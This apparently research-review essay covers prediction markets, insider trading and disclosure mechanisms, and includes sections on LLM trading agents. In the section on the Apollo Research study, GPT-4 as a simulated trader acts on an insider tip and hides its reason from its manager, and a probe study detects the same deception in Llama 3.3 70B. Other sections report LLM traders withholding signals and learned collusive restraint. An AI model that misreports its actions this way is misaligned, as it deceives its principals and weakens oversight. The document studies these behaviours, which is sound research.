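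In earlier studies from the same research programme, polls were more accurate than order-book markets when both used ordinary crowds. The markets did worse than the polls when a question was months from its answer, and about as well in the last few weeks. This pattern could arise because traders hold back until late, or because they are reluctant to tie up a limited budget for months. An experiment in the 2024 paper supports a third explanation, that traders had too few people to trade with. Using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared order books with the logarithmic market scoring rule, which always offers a trade. The scoring-rule market was more accurate, especially soon after a question opened and on questions that attracted few traders.

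Accuracy also depends on how researchers combine the reports. Corgnet and colleagues cite the earlier study, which covered 261 events, as a success for markets because prices beat the simple average of the polls. The polls beat prices only after an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and moved the combined probability further from 0.5. A principal who replaces a market with scored reports may get more honest answers but still lose accuracy by combining them badly.

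### Informed traders in real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what a trader believed, but US securities law creates an exception. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company and intends to influence it must disclose the stake and the recent purchases behind it. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (2015), Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos used these filings to study investors who knew before anyone else that they were about to campaign for changes at the company.

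On the days when these investors bought, the usual statistical signs of informed trading were weaker than normal. The investors bought when the market was busy, and they often placed standing offers to buy and waited for sellers to accept them. Both habits reduce price impact, which is what an informed trader should want under Kyle's theory. Because the filings show who was informed and when they traded, this is unusually good evidence of people timing their orders to keep the price from moving. A search for insiders based on price impact can therefore miss the traders who are best at hiding their information.

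Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Price formation in field prediction markets*, had no such filings and tried to identify informed traders from their orders alone. In Kyle's model, the informed trader buys less as the price approaches the asset's value, while noise traders ignore the price. They therefore looked for traders who responded to the price and checked whether those traders' orders added information to it. They studied a market on geopolitical and financial events that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. According to Galanis, informed traders were a small minority, only they earned the profits expected of informed traders, and markets that included them forecast better.

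This supports Kyle's division of traders into a few who are informed and many who aren't, but it doesn't show that the informed ones traded slowly. A trader who moved the price to their own belief in one step would also stop buying as the price approached that belief, and so would pass the same test.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues found a similar minority on Polymarket, using data on 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains their test. The test keeps the events, amounts, prices and times of an account's trades, but randomly switches the direction of its bets on each event. After 10,000 repetitions, an account counts as skilled if its real profit exceeds at least 95% of the simulated profits. About 3% of accounts qualified. When the researchers split the events into two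 sets, 44% of the accounts that were skilled in the first set were also skilled in the second, far more than the roughly 5% expected from luck.

The test varies only whether a trader bought or sold, so it cannot show whether skilled traders acted early or late. But The Jerusalem Post reports another of the paper's findings, that these accounts tend to react first to new information. That looks more like rivals competing to trade first than traders patiently releasing what they know. The finding probably applies to news that many people can find, since a trader who alone knows something has no rivals to beat.

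Limits on how much traders can spend can also keep information out of a price. On Kalshi in 2024, Crane and Strumpf found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, had a worse Brier score in the presidential race (0.219) than the markets without such a cap. The exchanges differed in other ways, but one would expect this gap if well-informed traders on PredictIt could not buy enough to correct the price, even if none of them were hiding what they believed.

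### Suspected insiders on Polymarket

The clearest examples of prediction-market traders with private information involve secrets. In the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts on a strike by that date, some for as little as 0.10, and made about $1.2 million. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one of them, "Magamyman", first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. That account made about $553,000. Another account turned $38,500 into roughly $485,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If it held its contracts until the market resolved, it paid an average of less than 0.10 for each.

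Such prices suggest that little of the secret had reached the market. Nechepurenko measures this with an information leakage score, which is

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If the Iran contract had opened at 0.10, for example, a price of 0.17 would have meant a score of 0.07/0.90, or about 8%. We can't tell from the score who moved the price. A high score might come from one insider, a group, or many traders who heard the same rumour. If the score is low, insiders may have held back or traded too little to move the price much, or there may not have been any insiders.

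Suspicious bets tend to come late. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, covers the 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It reports an unusual number of successful bets on unlikely outcomes shortly before markets closed. In the last twelve hours, more long-shot bets won than lost.

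A late bet is withholding only if the trader knew the secret earlier. Military plans can change until the last moment, and many people may learn of an operation only hours before it begins. Contracts with deadlines can also lead traders to wait. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. A trader who knows that an attack is planned but not when has a strong reason to wait, because the attack might come a day after the contract expires. If such a trader bets late, the delay reflects real doubt about the outcome.

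Gradual buying is also harder to hide on Polymarket, because transactions are public and other traders and automated programs watch for unusual bets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes ACDC research finding that after one account bet on US military action in Iran hours before the bombing, two others followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. An insider who buys a little at a time risks paying more for the rest once the copying starts. It may therefore be more profitable to buy quickly from a new account, which hides the trader's identity and has no record to attract followers, than to hide the size of the purchase by spreading orders out, as Kyle's insider does.

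### How many insiders are there?

Several teams have tried to count suspicious traders across the whole platform.

| Search | What it looks for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Mitts and Ofir | Large, concentrated, profitable bets placed shortly before an event | 210,718 suspicious pairings of an account with a market; 69.9% won |
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | New accounts that bet heavily on one event, profit and go quiet | 1,950 accounts |
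| ACDC | Accounts, usually new, that place a large bet on an unlikely outcome and then leave | 566 accounts, 152 of them active in military markets, where they won 97.2% of the time on average |

The high win rates may partly reflect how the trades were selected. Mitts and Ofir use profitability as one of their five signals for flagging a trade, so flagged trades should win more often than others even if no insiders exist. ACDC's typical account also placed a lucrative bet before it disappeared. Mitts and Ofir estimate total anomalous profits of $143 million, or only about $680 per pairing. Most of the trades they flag therefore look quite unlike Magamyman's, and they accept that some may be coincidences or one side of a hedge.

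These searches also miss the traders who hold back most. Mitts and Ofir exclude positions below $500 and say they cannot detect people who deliberately keep their bets small. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' skill test covers only accounts that have traded on at least ten events, which excludes anyone who uses an account once. Their separate search for one-off insiders covers those accounts, but Nechepurenko notes that nobody has published how often it is right.

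A criminal investigation can establish what a trader knew and when. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the Venezuela operation to make $409,881 in thirteen Polymarket trades. Nechepurenko calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. The one-off insider search had flagged an account whose profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the other 1,949 accounts belonged to insiders.

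Even a proven case would leave the motive for concealment unclear. Someone who trades on a military secret might open a new account, bet late and say nothing to avoid prison, to avoid moving the price, or both. A lawful trader with a private poll has only the price to worry about. The activist investors are better evidence of how the profit motive alone affects traders, because the law allowed their purchases and required them to disclose the trades later, and they still timed their purchases to keep the price down.

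## Do AI agents that trade for profit hold back?

A developer can prompt an AI agent to pursue trading profit or train it on the profit it earns. A prompted language model brings habits from its earlier training, whereas an agent trained on profit can learn by trial and error that waiting or bluffing raises its profit. In experiments, prompted agents have often not revealed their private signals, but not in ways that would clearly raise their profits. Some agents trained on profit have traded less than competing traders should. When researchers looked for the cause, they mostly found a flaw in learning or a fixed habit.

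### Three language models in one market

Galanis tested prompted agents in markets where he knew exactly what information each one had. Three agents traded a contract on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on whether sales had passed 1 million in countries A, B and C, considered separately. Each of these three facts had an independent 50% chance of being true. The agents took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, using a logarithmic market scoring rule with *b* = 100. Before each turn, the agent received a prompt listing past trades, the agent's own earlier notes and how various trades would change the price.

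Half of the markets allowed public comments. Galanis also varied the agents' goal. Agents given a myopic prompt were instructed to maximise their expected payoff in the current round and ignore later ones. Agents given a strategic prompt were instructed to maximise their total payoff and consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs.

In January 2026 he ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. He then ran another 1,728 in which the prompt also included a summary of the earlier results. In April he ran 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three facts were true in every structure except the medium one, where the last was false. The January figures in the table cover only the first 1,772 markets.

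| Structure | Each agent knows | Contract pays if | Median probability given to the truth, January | Final price within 0.1 of the truth, January | Same, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

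In the very hard structure, honest trading leaves the price at 0.5 for two rounds, and the last agent has to work out why. The first agent sets the price at 0.5 because it knows that B and C are true, so the contract pays only if A is false. The agent would have set the price at 0 if B and C had both been false, so everyone learns that at least one of them is true. The second agent knows that A and C are true and also chooses 0.5. If C had been false, the second agent would have deduced that B was true and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third agent knows that A and B are true and can infer from the second agent's price that C is too, so the contract is worthless.

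The April models did no better on this structure, but their markets ended near certainty on the wrong answer less often (10.4%, down from 30.3%) and near 0.5 more often (66.0%, up from 37.6%).

Withholding can't explain most of these failures. In a three-round market, each agent has only one turn, so it gains nothing by withholding its signal. Yet the average squared error in the first wave's very hard markets was 0.46 with three rounds and about 0.43 with six or nine. The agents seem to have had trouble inferring what the others knew.

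Markets of AI traders can also perform poorly because the traders make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on questions about common misconceptions. A fixed rule converted each agent's stated confidence into a bet, so no agent could choose to delay or bluff. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy of the model (70.2%). The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70. *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are as useful as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters, so these ten agents were as useful as about 1.4.

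### Did the agents delay their trades?

The strategic prompt had no detectable effect on the accuracy of final prices in Galanis's study. This is little evidence about whether agents withheld information, because he deliberately used separable contracts, whose prices should eventually reach the truth under either prompt, even if agents delay revealing what they know.

The path of the price is more informative. Suppose an easy market opens at 0.5 and the other two agents bet truthfully. The first agent expects to earn £13 if it reveals its signal at once, and £35 if it waits until the others have traded. Waiting earns more because half the time the others' signals conflict and leave the price at 0.5, and the first agent's signal then settles the answer. A strategic agent with more than one turn therefore has good reason to wait. But in the easy and medium structures, prices in the teams that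 scored highest on a general index of AI capability stayed close to those that truthful betting would produce. This comparison pools the myopic and strategic prompts, so some agents may still have delayed, but there is no sign that agents in the most capable teams generally did.

Many of the agents were not good at making money. In the first wave, the average trader lost £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. In one easy market, which Galanis prints in part, the first agent had a strategic prompt and knew that A was true. It correctly calculated a probability of 0.75, then bought 534 contracts and drove the price from 0.50 to about 0.995. In its private note, it wrongly described this price as below its belief. Given its belief of 0.75, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65, whereas stopping at a price of 0.75 would have had an expected profit of £13.

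The agent left its signal out of its public comment, saying only that the probability was well above 0.50. But it then overpaid for the contract, and the trade revealed its signal, because an agent that knew A was false would have valued the contract at 0.25 and pushed the price down.

### Short messages are weak evidence of a motive

Galanis measured "information hoarding" by subtracting the length of each agent's public message from the length of its private note. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public messages 40. In 99% of the markets that allowed comments, the private notes were longer on average.

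A private note that is longer than the public message doesn't show that the agent meant to hide anything. The models had no memory between turns, so the private note was where an agent could save its calculations for later. The public message was a comment for other people to read, and it could be short simply because comments usually are. Counting the words the two texts share has a similar weakness, because a brief summary will omit many of the words in a longer calculation.

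For a third measure, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each public message revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Galanis ranked these from most to least candid and called a move down the ranking an increase in deception, although an agent that withholds its signal hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. This measure is more relevant to concealment than a word count, but it depends on another model's judgement and doesn't show why an agent withheld its signal.

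The agents' reticence looks more like a habit than a response to what they could earn. If they hid their signals for profit, they should have been more guarded when the strategic prompt told them to think about later rounds. That prompt widened the gap between private and public messages by less than one word and had no detectable effect on deception. The agents should also have been more candid in three-round markets, where a message couldn't reduce an agent's later profit because the agent had no later turn. After allowing for the round in which an agent posted, Galanis found no significant difference in deception between these and longer markets.

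Information about earlier results had a larger effect. In the second wave, each agent saw its own capability score and those of its rivals. It also read that more capable agents had earned more and that public comments had not affected accuracy. Nothing in the prompt suggested hiding anything. The gap in length between private and public messages widened by about 15 words, and the odds of a message falling into a less candid category were about 2.4 times as high.

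One possible reason is that agents saw less point in sharing information after learning that comments didn't improve accuracy. Another is that the comparison with rivals made them more competitive. The larger word gap may simply reflect longer calculations about a longer prompt. Galanis used the same model versions as before, but because all these markets came later, he treats the difference as an association.

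The timing of candid messages doesn't fit a plan either. Agents were more likely to reveal their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when the third agent acted, than in the rounds between. In a nine-round market, the third agent became more open in round 6, although a planner would have kept its signal private because it would trade again in round 9. The first two agents had their last turns in rounds 4 and 5 of a six-round market, when candour could not have hurt them, but they showed at most a weak rise in candour.

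Galanis suggests that the agents reacted to 3, 6 and 9 because the prompt named them as possible market lengths. He can't fully separate this from some other effect of trading third. Under either explanation, the agents weren't working backwards from their own last turns. The analysis covers only the January markets, and the more capable April models may have communicated differently.

### The agent that hid an insider tip

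*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, 2023) describes an earlier and clearer case of misreporting. GPT-4 worked as a stock trader at a simulated firm. It received an insider tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, even though it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade, although nobody had instructed it to deceive.

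Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, in the same scenario and found that it also concealed its insider trading. They could usually tell its honest responses from its deceptive ones by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal activations.

These experiments show that a prompted trading agent can mislead the person it works for, but they don't isolate the profit motive. GPT-4's obvious reason to lie was to avoid its manager's disapproval, and an employee on a fixed salary would have had the same reason to hide a forbidden trade. The manager was not a rival trader, and an honest explanation after the purchase would not have moved the price against GPT-4. The scenario was also designed to pressure the model, so the results don't show how often trading agents would misreport in ordinary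 use.

### Learning to trade gradually

*ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on profit reproduces the gradual trading of Kyle's insider. The informed trader knew an asset's value and traded for 20 rounds alongside noise traders. It traded against either 2 or 20 market makers, which were learning at the same time. The asset had a new value each simulated day, and training lasted 1,000 days.

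The result depended on the policy class, the set of strategies the agents could use. In the linear class, the informed trader chose a number β each round and ordered β times the gap between the asset's value and the price. The market makers chose how far each share ordered would move the price. Prices then moved steadily towards the true value. With 20 market makers, the remaining error halved every 2.4 to 3.6 rounds.

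In the nonlinear class, the trader and the market makers chose their orders and prices directly. With 20 market makers, the error shrank very slowly or not at all. In one version, the price drifted towards the lowest level the simulation allowed, whether it started above or below the true value. Cheridito and colleagues think the agents were exploiting predictable behaviour and the price limits, neither of which is present in Kyle's model.

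The successful version is limited evidence that agents learn to hold back. The researchers built the linear class around trading in proportion to the remaining error, which is most of Kyle's solution. The price also approached the value much faster than in Kyle's continuous model, where half of the error remains at midday. It converged faster with two market makers than with 20, so the speed depended partly on how market makers set prices. Without a myopic trader for comparison, the price's gradual movement doesn't show that the informed trader was saving information for later rounds.

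### Learning to trade too little

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed speculators that learned to trade in a repeated market like Kyle's. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The learner experiments at first and later chooses the action with the highest estimate. The speculators came to earn more than competing traders should, without agreement, communication or intent. They did so by reacting too little to their information. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this makes prices less informative and the market less liquid.

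In the earlier example, a share is worth 70 and the public estimate is 50. Two informed traders competing in a single round move the expected price to 63.3. If they instead chose their orders to maximise their joint profit, with price impact unchanged, each would buy a quarter less. The expected price would be 60 and their combined profit would rise by an eighth. This differs from the slow release of information in Kyle's model with many rounds, because the speculators receive new information each period and cannot later use what they leave out of the price.

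Dou and colleagues find two ways the speculators learn this restraint. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which a trader holds back because a suspicious price movement would make its rivals trade aggressively. This works only when there is little noise, because random orders make it hard to tell whether a rival has traded too much. The other is a learning error they call over-pruning bias. Noise changes a trader's profit in proportion to the size of its order, so a large order can do very badly through bad luck. The trader may then abandon large orders and never discover that they are better on average.

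Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. The objection has some merit, especially where over-pruning causes the behaviour. But the price leaves out the same information whatever the behaviour is called. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since preventing retaliation would not help a trader that has learned the wrong lesson from noise.

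Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested which of these causes was at work. They copied a running market, made one agent trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared its rival's later trades with those in the original. If fear of punishment had kept the traders cautious, the rival should have responded. In their main trading test, two Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits, but the rival never responded and trading more was profitable. Learners that considered only the current period, and so had no reason to fear retaliation, traded even less. Tran and Yu traced the restraint to over-pruning, and it disappeared when they also updated the estimates for orders the agent had not tried. With much less noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make aggressive trading unprofitable.

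### Language models trained on profit

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade for profit, each against copies of itself. Qwen3-0.6B learned to set its order equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In a market with a lot of noise trading, this was close to the order a cartel would choose, and the agents earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit. But they traded the same way when alone and did not respond when a rival changed its trading. Training that rewarded only current profit produced the same rule. In a market with less noise, where that rule would have been far more aggressive than competitive trading, Qwen3-0.6B traded close to the competitive amount. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in both markets.

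Without any such training, GPT-5.5 also traded close to the competitive amount when prompted to maximise total profit, but other prompted models did not. Qwen3-8B, for example, failed to adjust its orders properly to the amount of noise, so its trading looked highly aggressive in one market and like a cartel's in another. A principal who watched only the second market could easily mistake this for deliberate restraint.

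What a model learned also depended on its training partner. Tran and Yu showed this in a separate game where two firms set prices. Against a rival that copied its last price, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its own price high. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts. A temporary price war would have deterred that rival and eventually paid off, but no model learned to start one, because the models rarely tried it. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

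This result suggests that training for profit would reinforce some forms of concealment more easily than others. Galanis's agents already left their signals out of many public messages, so training would have many examples to reinforce if the omissions proved profitable. A bluff that loses money at first and profits only several turns later may occur too rarely for training to reinforce it. But Tran and Yu's trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters, and a more capable model might devise such a strategy without first trying it by chance.

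### Less private information without withholding

More capable AI can also make prices reveal less private information when nobody is holding back. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who combine a private clue with a forecast based on public records. If an investor's AI can predict a company's sales from published reports, a private clue from a supplier changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on it. In one calculation, the precision with which prices revealed new private information fell by about 16% after advanced AI entered the market and investors retrained their forecasts.

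Shimao found a similar pattern in language models' forecasts of company earnings. Given the same financial data and past returns in 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6% less than GPT-5.2 to a hypothetical private estimate. In this model of investors, each one acts on its honest forecast. A weak response to a signal may therefore be correct, so a test for withholding has to measure what an agent believes after seeing its signal.

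### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a language model on profit in a market where its private signal stayed useful for several rounds. Galanis's agents could save a signal for later, but he didn't train them on their profits. Tran and Yu did train language models on profit, but the asset's value changed every period and each trader learned it privately, so traders had no information to save for later periods. The informed trader in Cheridito and colleagues' experiment could use its information for 20 rounds, but it was a small neural network that couldn't send messages.

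A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on markets where the signals are substitutes and another on markets where they are complements. If training for profit leads models to withhold information, the copy trained on complements should learn to trade later, as people did in Jian and Sami's fixed-order markets. Researchers could then ask each copy for its belief through a sealed channel, to see whether any evasive habits learned from trading persist there.

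## Can profit-seeking agents be made to disclose?

A trader conceals its belief when it expects to earn more by trading on that belief later. A principal can try to remove that expectation by changing how often traders may trade, what later trades pay, or what traders must publish. Each of these changes costs money, discourages people from gathering information that becomes available late, or gives traders a new reason to mislead.

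### One turn each

If each trader may trade only once, at a time the principal sets, no trader has a reason to conceal anything under a market scoring rule. In the market where an event happens only if two bits are both 1, Alice's trade reveals her bit, Bob then trades knowing both bits, and the price is correct after two trades.

Limiting the number of trades is not enough if traders can choose when to trade. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, give an example in which the price is 0.5, one agent believes the probability is 0.4, and another believes it is 0.7. Under the natural-log score, the first agent expects to earn 0.020 by trading immediately. If it waits for the other agent to move the price to 0.7, and its own belief stays at 0.4, it expects to earn 0.192.

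Limiting each trader to one turn also has drawbacks. A trader that learns something after its turn cannot update the price to reflect it. The principal must also check identities, because a trader with two accounts gets two turns.

### Paying less for later trades

Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule, which multiplies the usual payment for the *i*-th trade by δ^(*i*−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. The multiplier scales that trade's possible gains and losses by the same factor, so the best single trade is still to move the price to one's belief.

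In the two-bit market, Alice expects to earn 0.311 bits by revealing at once and 0.5 bits by waiting for Bob. Revealing at once becomes the better choice if the market multiplies her later payment by less than about 0.62. Her later trade is the third in the market, so its multiplier is δ², and δ must be below about 0.79 for her to prefer revealing at once.

That threshold averages over the two bits Alice might hold. If she holds a 0, she earns 0.415 by revealing it, so she prefers to reveal when the multiplier is below 0.83. If she holds a 1, she earns only 0.208, so the multiplier must be below 0.42 for her to prefer revealing. Between those values, she would want to wait only if she held a 1, but Bob could then infer her bit from her silence and leave her nothing to earn.

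Discounting makes bluffing less frequent but doesn't eliminate it. In the version of the game where Alice may only bet truthfully or act as if she had a 1, she bluffs one time in three when she has a 0. If the market halves her later payment, then by the same calculation she bluffs one time in 15. She never stops entirely, because her potential profit from a fully trusting Bob is unlimited, and remains so when halved.

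Chen and colleagues also prove that discounting limits how long traders can hold back when their signals are independent. Take the two-bit market with no last turn, and suppose the multiplier falls by a factor of δ after each of Bob's trades. The available profit is 0.811 bits. In equilibrium Alice and Bob each expect at least 0.311, which is what one bit earns alone, so together they expect at least 0.622. Let *D* be the average profit still available after each has traded once. The first two trades pay 0.811 − *D*, and all later trades together pay at most δ*D*. Therefore

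0.811 − *D* + δ*D* ≥ 0.622, or *D* ≤ 0.189/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.5, at most 0.38 bits of error can remain after the first two trades. Chen and colleagues repeat the argument from each new price to show that the remaining error shrinks at least exponentially with the number of trades. Without a discount, the limit disappears. The result also doesn't cover events that happen when exactly one of two bits is 1, because a trader who knows only one bit can't profit from it and so has no reason to trade early.

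The discount doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss, because the sponsor's total payment is a weighted average of the scores of all the prices, minus the score of the opening price. With δ = 0.5, the first trader's price has half the weight, whereas in the ordinary market only the final price counts. The sponsor therefore rewards early accuracy more and late information less. The tenth trade would earn 1/512 of its normal payment, so few people would research anything that happened after trading began. Discounting works better for a question whose evidence all exists at the start than for one like a drug approval, where evidence arrives over months.

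### Making pay independent of other traders

Ghoneim and Williamson want truthful reporting to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do, which economists call strategy-proofness. One of their markets pays each agent as if it had traded immediately after the report that would have given it the highest expected profit. The agent that believes 0.4 then gets the terms worth 0.192 even if it trades first, so it has no reason to wait. Another version, meant to discourage agents from misleading one another, pays only for each agent's last report and compares that report with an estimate that someone else formed independently.

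These payments no longer cancel out between traders, so the sponsor's worst-case loss grows with the number of traders. Under the Brier score, the sponsor of an ordinary yes/no market that opens at 0.5 can lose at most 0.25, while the sponsor of a strategy-proof market with ten agents can lose 10. Under the log score, the possible loss has no limit, because the market may compare an agent's report with one arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

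Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no smaller loss would be enough. That seems true only if each agent must earn as much as it could have made by timing its trade well. The sponsor could instead pay each agent the log score of its own report minus that of the opening price. No agent could then gain by affecting anyone else's report, and with *b* = 100 the maximum loss for ten agents would be about 693, ten times that of the ordinary market. But the sponsor would in effect be scoring ten forecasters separately, which is no longer much of a market.

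The paper's final version, meant to work under any conditions, can pay agents more for misreporting their beliefs than for reporting them truthfully. Each agent submits two estimates, one formed alone and one formed after hearing from others, and the market pays for whichever does better once the outcome is known. Suppose the comparison estimate is 0.5 and the market uses the Brier score. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 and submits 0.7 twice expects to earn 0.04. If it submits 1 and 0 instead, it is certain to earn 0.25, because one of the two must be right.

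### Publishing every trade

US law requires company insiders to report their trades in the company's shares. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds such a rule to Kyle's model and finds that prices then reflect information faster and the insider earns less. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives formulas that apply to the earlier two-round example, in which an insider knows that a share priced at 50 is worth 70.

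| | No disclosure | Disclosure after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected purchase in round 1 | 943 shares | 1,000 shares |
| Variance left after round 1 | 69% | 50% |
| Variance left after round 2 | 35% | None |
| Insider's expected profit | 22,100 | 20,000 |

The insider would also expect to make 20,000 if it could trade only once, so disclosure eliminates the extra profit from a second round.

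However, disclosure gives the insider a reason to make its orders partly random. If its order depended only on the share's value, market makers could work out the value from the disclosed order and would stop adjusting the price in response to later orders. The insider could then place a misleading order in round 1 and make an unlimited profit in round 2. In equilibrium, the insider adds a random number of shares to its first order, with a standard deviation of 500 in this example. An insider who knew the share was worth 52 would start with an order to buy 100 shares, but the random amount would turn it into a sale 42% of the time.

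Disclosure also speeds up price adjustment less than the two-round example suggests. With disclosure, the variance falls by the same amount in each round, but when trading is almost continuous, Kyle's insider reveals information at that rate even without disclosure. A principal who reads the price at midday would then learn no more with disclosure than without it, although the insider's average profit would halve.

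Insiders who keep learning have less need to add noise. Yan, Yang and colleagues show in *Kyle Meets Friedman* that an insider saves some of its private information, as people save income, when it expects to have less later. If an insider will trade twice and all its information arrives before the first trade, it uses half and hides the rest for the second. If at least half is still to come, it uses everything it has and adds no noise. Risk aversion matters too. *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (2011) describes a 2004 model by Zhang in which a risk-averse insider who must disclose its trades reveals its information slowly.

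Evidence from real markets is mostly about trading costs. In August 2002, US regulators cut the deadline for reporting insider trades from ten calendar days to two business days. Kim and Choi studied 4,046 stocks and found that spreads fell more for those with fewer market makers, as their model predicts. The average spread was 2.50% before and after the change, so they found a difference between stocks, not a general fall in costs.

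Some cryptocurrency exchanges do the opposite and hide order flow. *The Privacy Subsidy* (Nakamura, 2026) calculates the effect in a single round of Kyle's model when random noise is added to the orders the pricing program receives. If that noise varies as much as the noise traders' orders, the insider's average profit rises by 41%, at the expense of the exchange's liquidity providers. The price is just as informative as before because the insider trades more aggressively.

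### Paying a group for its joint forecast

Scoring forecasters individually removes their reason to hide beliefs from the principal, but forecasters who compete for rank still gain by hiding beliefs from each other. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* points out that a forecaster who shares information helps rivals overtake them. It suggests paying a group in proportion to the Brier score of its joint forecasts.

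In the two-bit example with the log score, Alice and Bob each expect 0.406 if they share their bits and split the reward equally. If Alice hides her bit and the group relies on Bob's, her half of the reward is 0.156. She loses 0.25 by hiding her bit, whereas in the market she gains by waiting.

Her bit adds 0.5 to the joint reward, but she receives only half of that, so she wouldn't bother to find it out if doing so cost her 0.3. In a group of ten she would receive a tenth. The principal can restore the incentive by paying every member the full group reward, but the total cost then grows with the size of the group. Rewarding only the final forecast also lets members wait until the last minute to share, so a principal who needs an early answer must score early forecasts as well.

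### Training one model to change another's prediction

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a training method called AI safety via market making. One model, the predictor, estimates how likely a human judge is to finally answer yes to a question. A second model, the persuader, offers an argument and gets a larger reward the further it moves that estimate. The predictor updates its estimate, and the process repeats. At the end the judge reads all the arguments and answers the question, and training moves the predictor's estimates towards that answer. After training, the developer discards the persuader and uses the predictor to answer questions.

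If the prediction settles at 0.7 and no further argument moves it, the judge would presumably hold that view after hearing every relevant argument. The persuader is like a trader who profits by bringing news to a market, and a stable price means that no profitable news remains.

The proposal depends on the persuader being myopic. If it cared about its total reward, it could wait, as Alice does, and release evidence in small pieces over many turns. If it cares only about the current turn, it should present at once all the evidence that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. Hubinger thought that developers could enforce myopia more easily than a limit on how far ahead a model plans, because they would only have to detect whether it plans over several steps at all.

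A critic in the discussion that followed doubted that training would settle on the truth even then. In the critic's example, a judge estimates the number of heads in many coin tosses but sees only the coins the persuader shows, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. The persuader would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true number of heads from the start and never changed its answer. The persuader can instead show coins at random, which keeps the judge's final count unpredictable and moves the prediction by about half a head each time. Hubinger replied that such a persuader takes account of how its own habits have shaped the predictor, so it isn't myopic in his sense. He accepted that training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee this stricter kind of myopia.

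Some false arguments may also persuade a human judge who has heard every reply, and the predictor would then learn to forecast the judge's mistake. Hubinger suggested letting the persuader question earlier versions of itself to expose lies, but this helps only if the judge can tell when a lie has really been exposed.

### What the language-model experiment tested

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with 16 language models. One copy of a model answered a yes/no question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, the "trader", read these and wrote one sentence intended to move the probability as far as possible. The first copy then answered again. The process stopped after ten answers, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows how much more accurate the final answers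 were than the first ones.

| Model family | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Scruples (moral dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: commonsense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | −1.0% |
| Qwen3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
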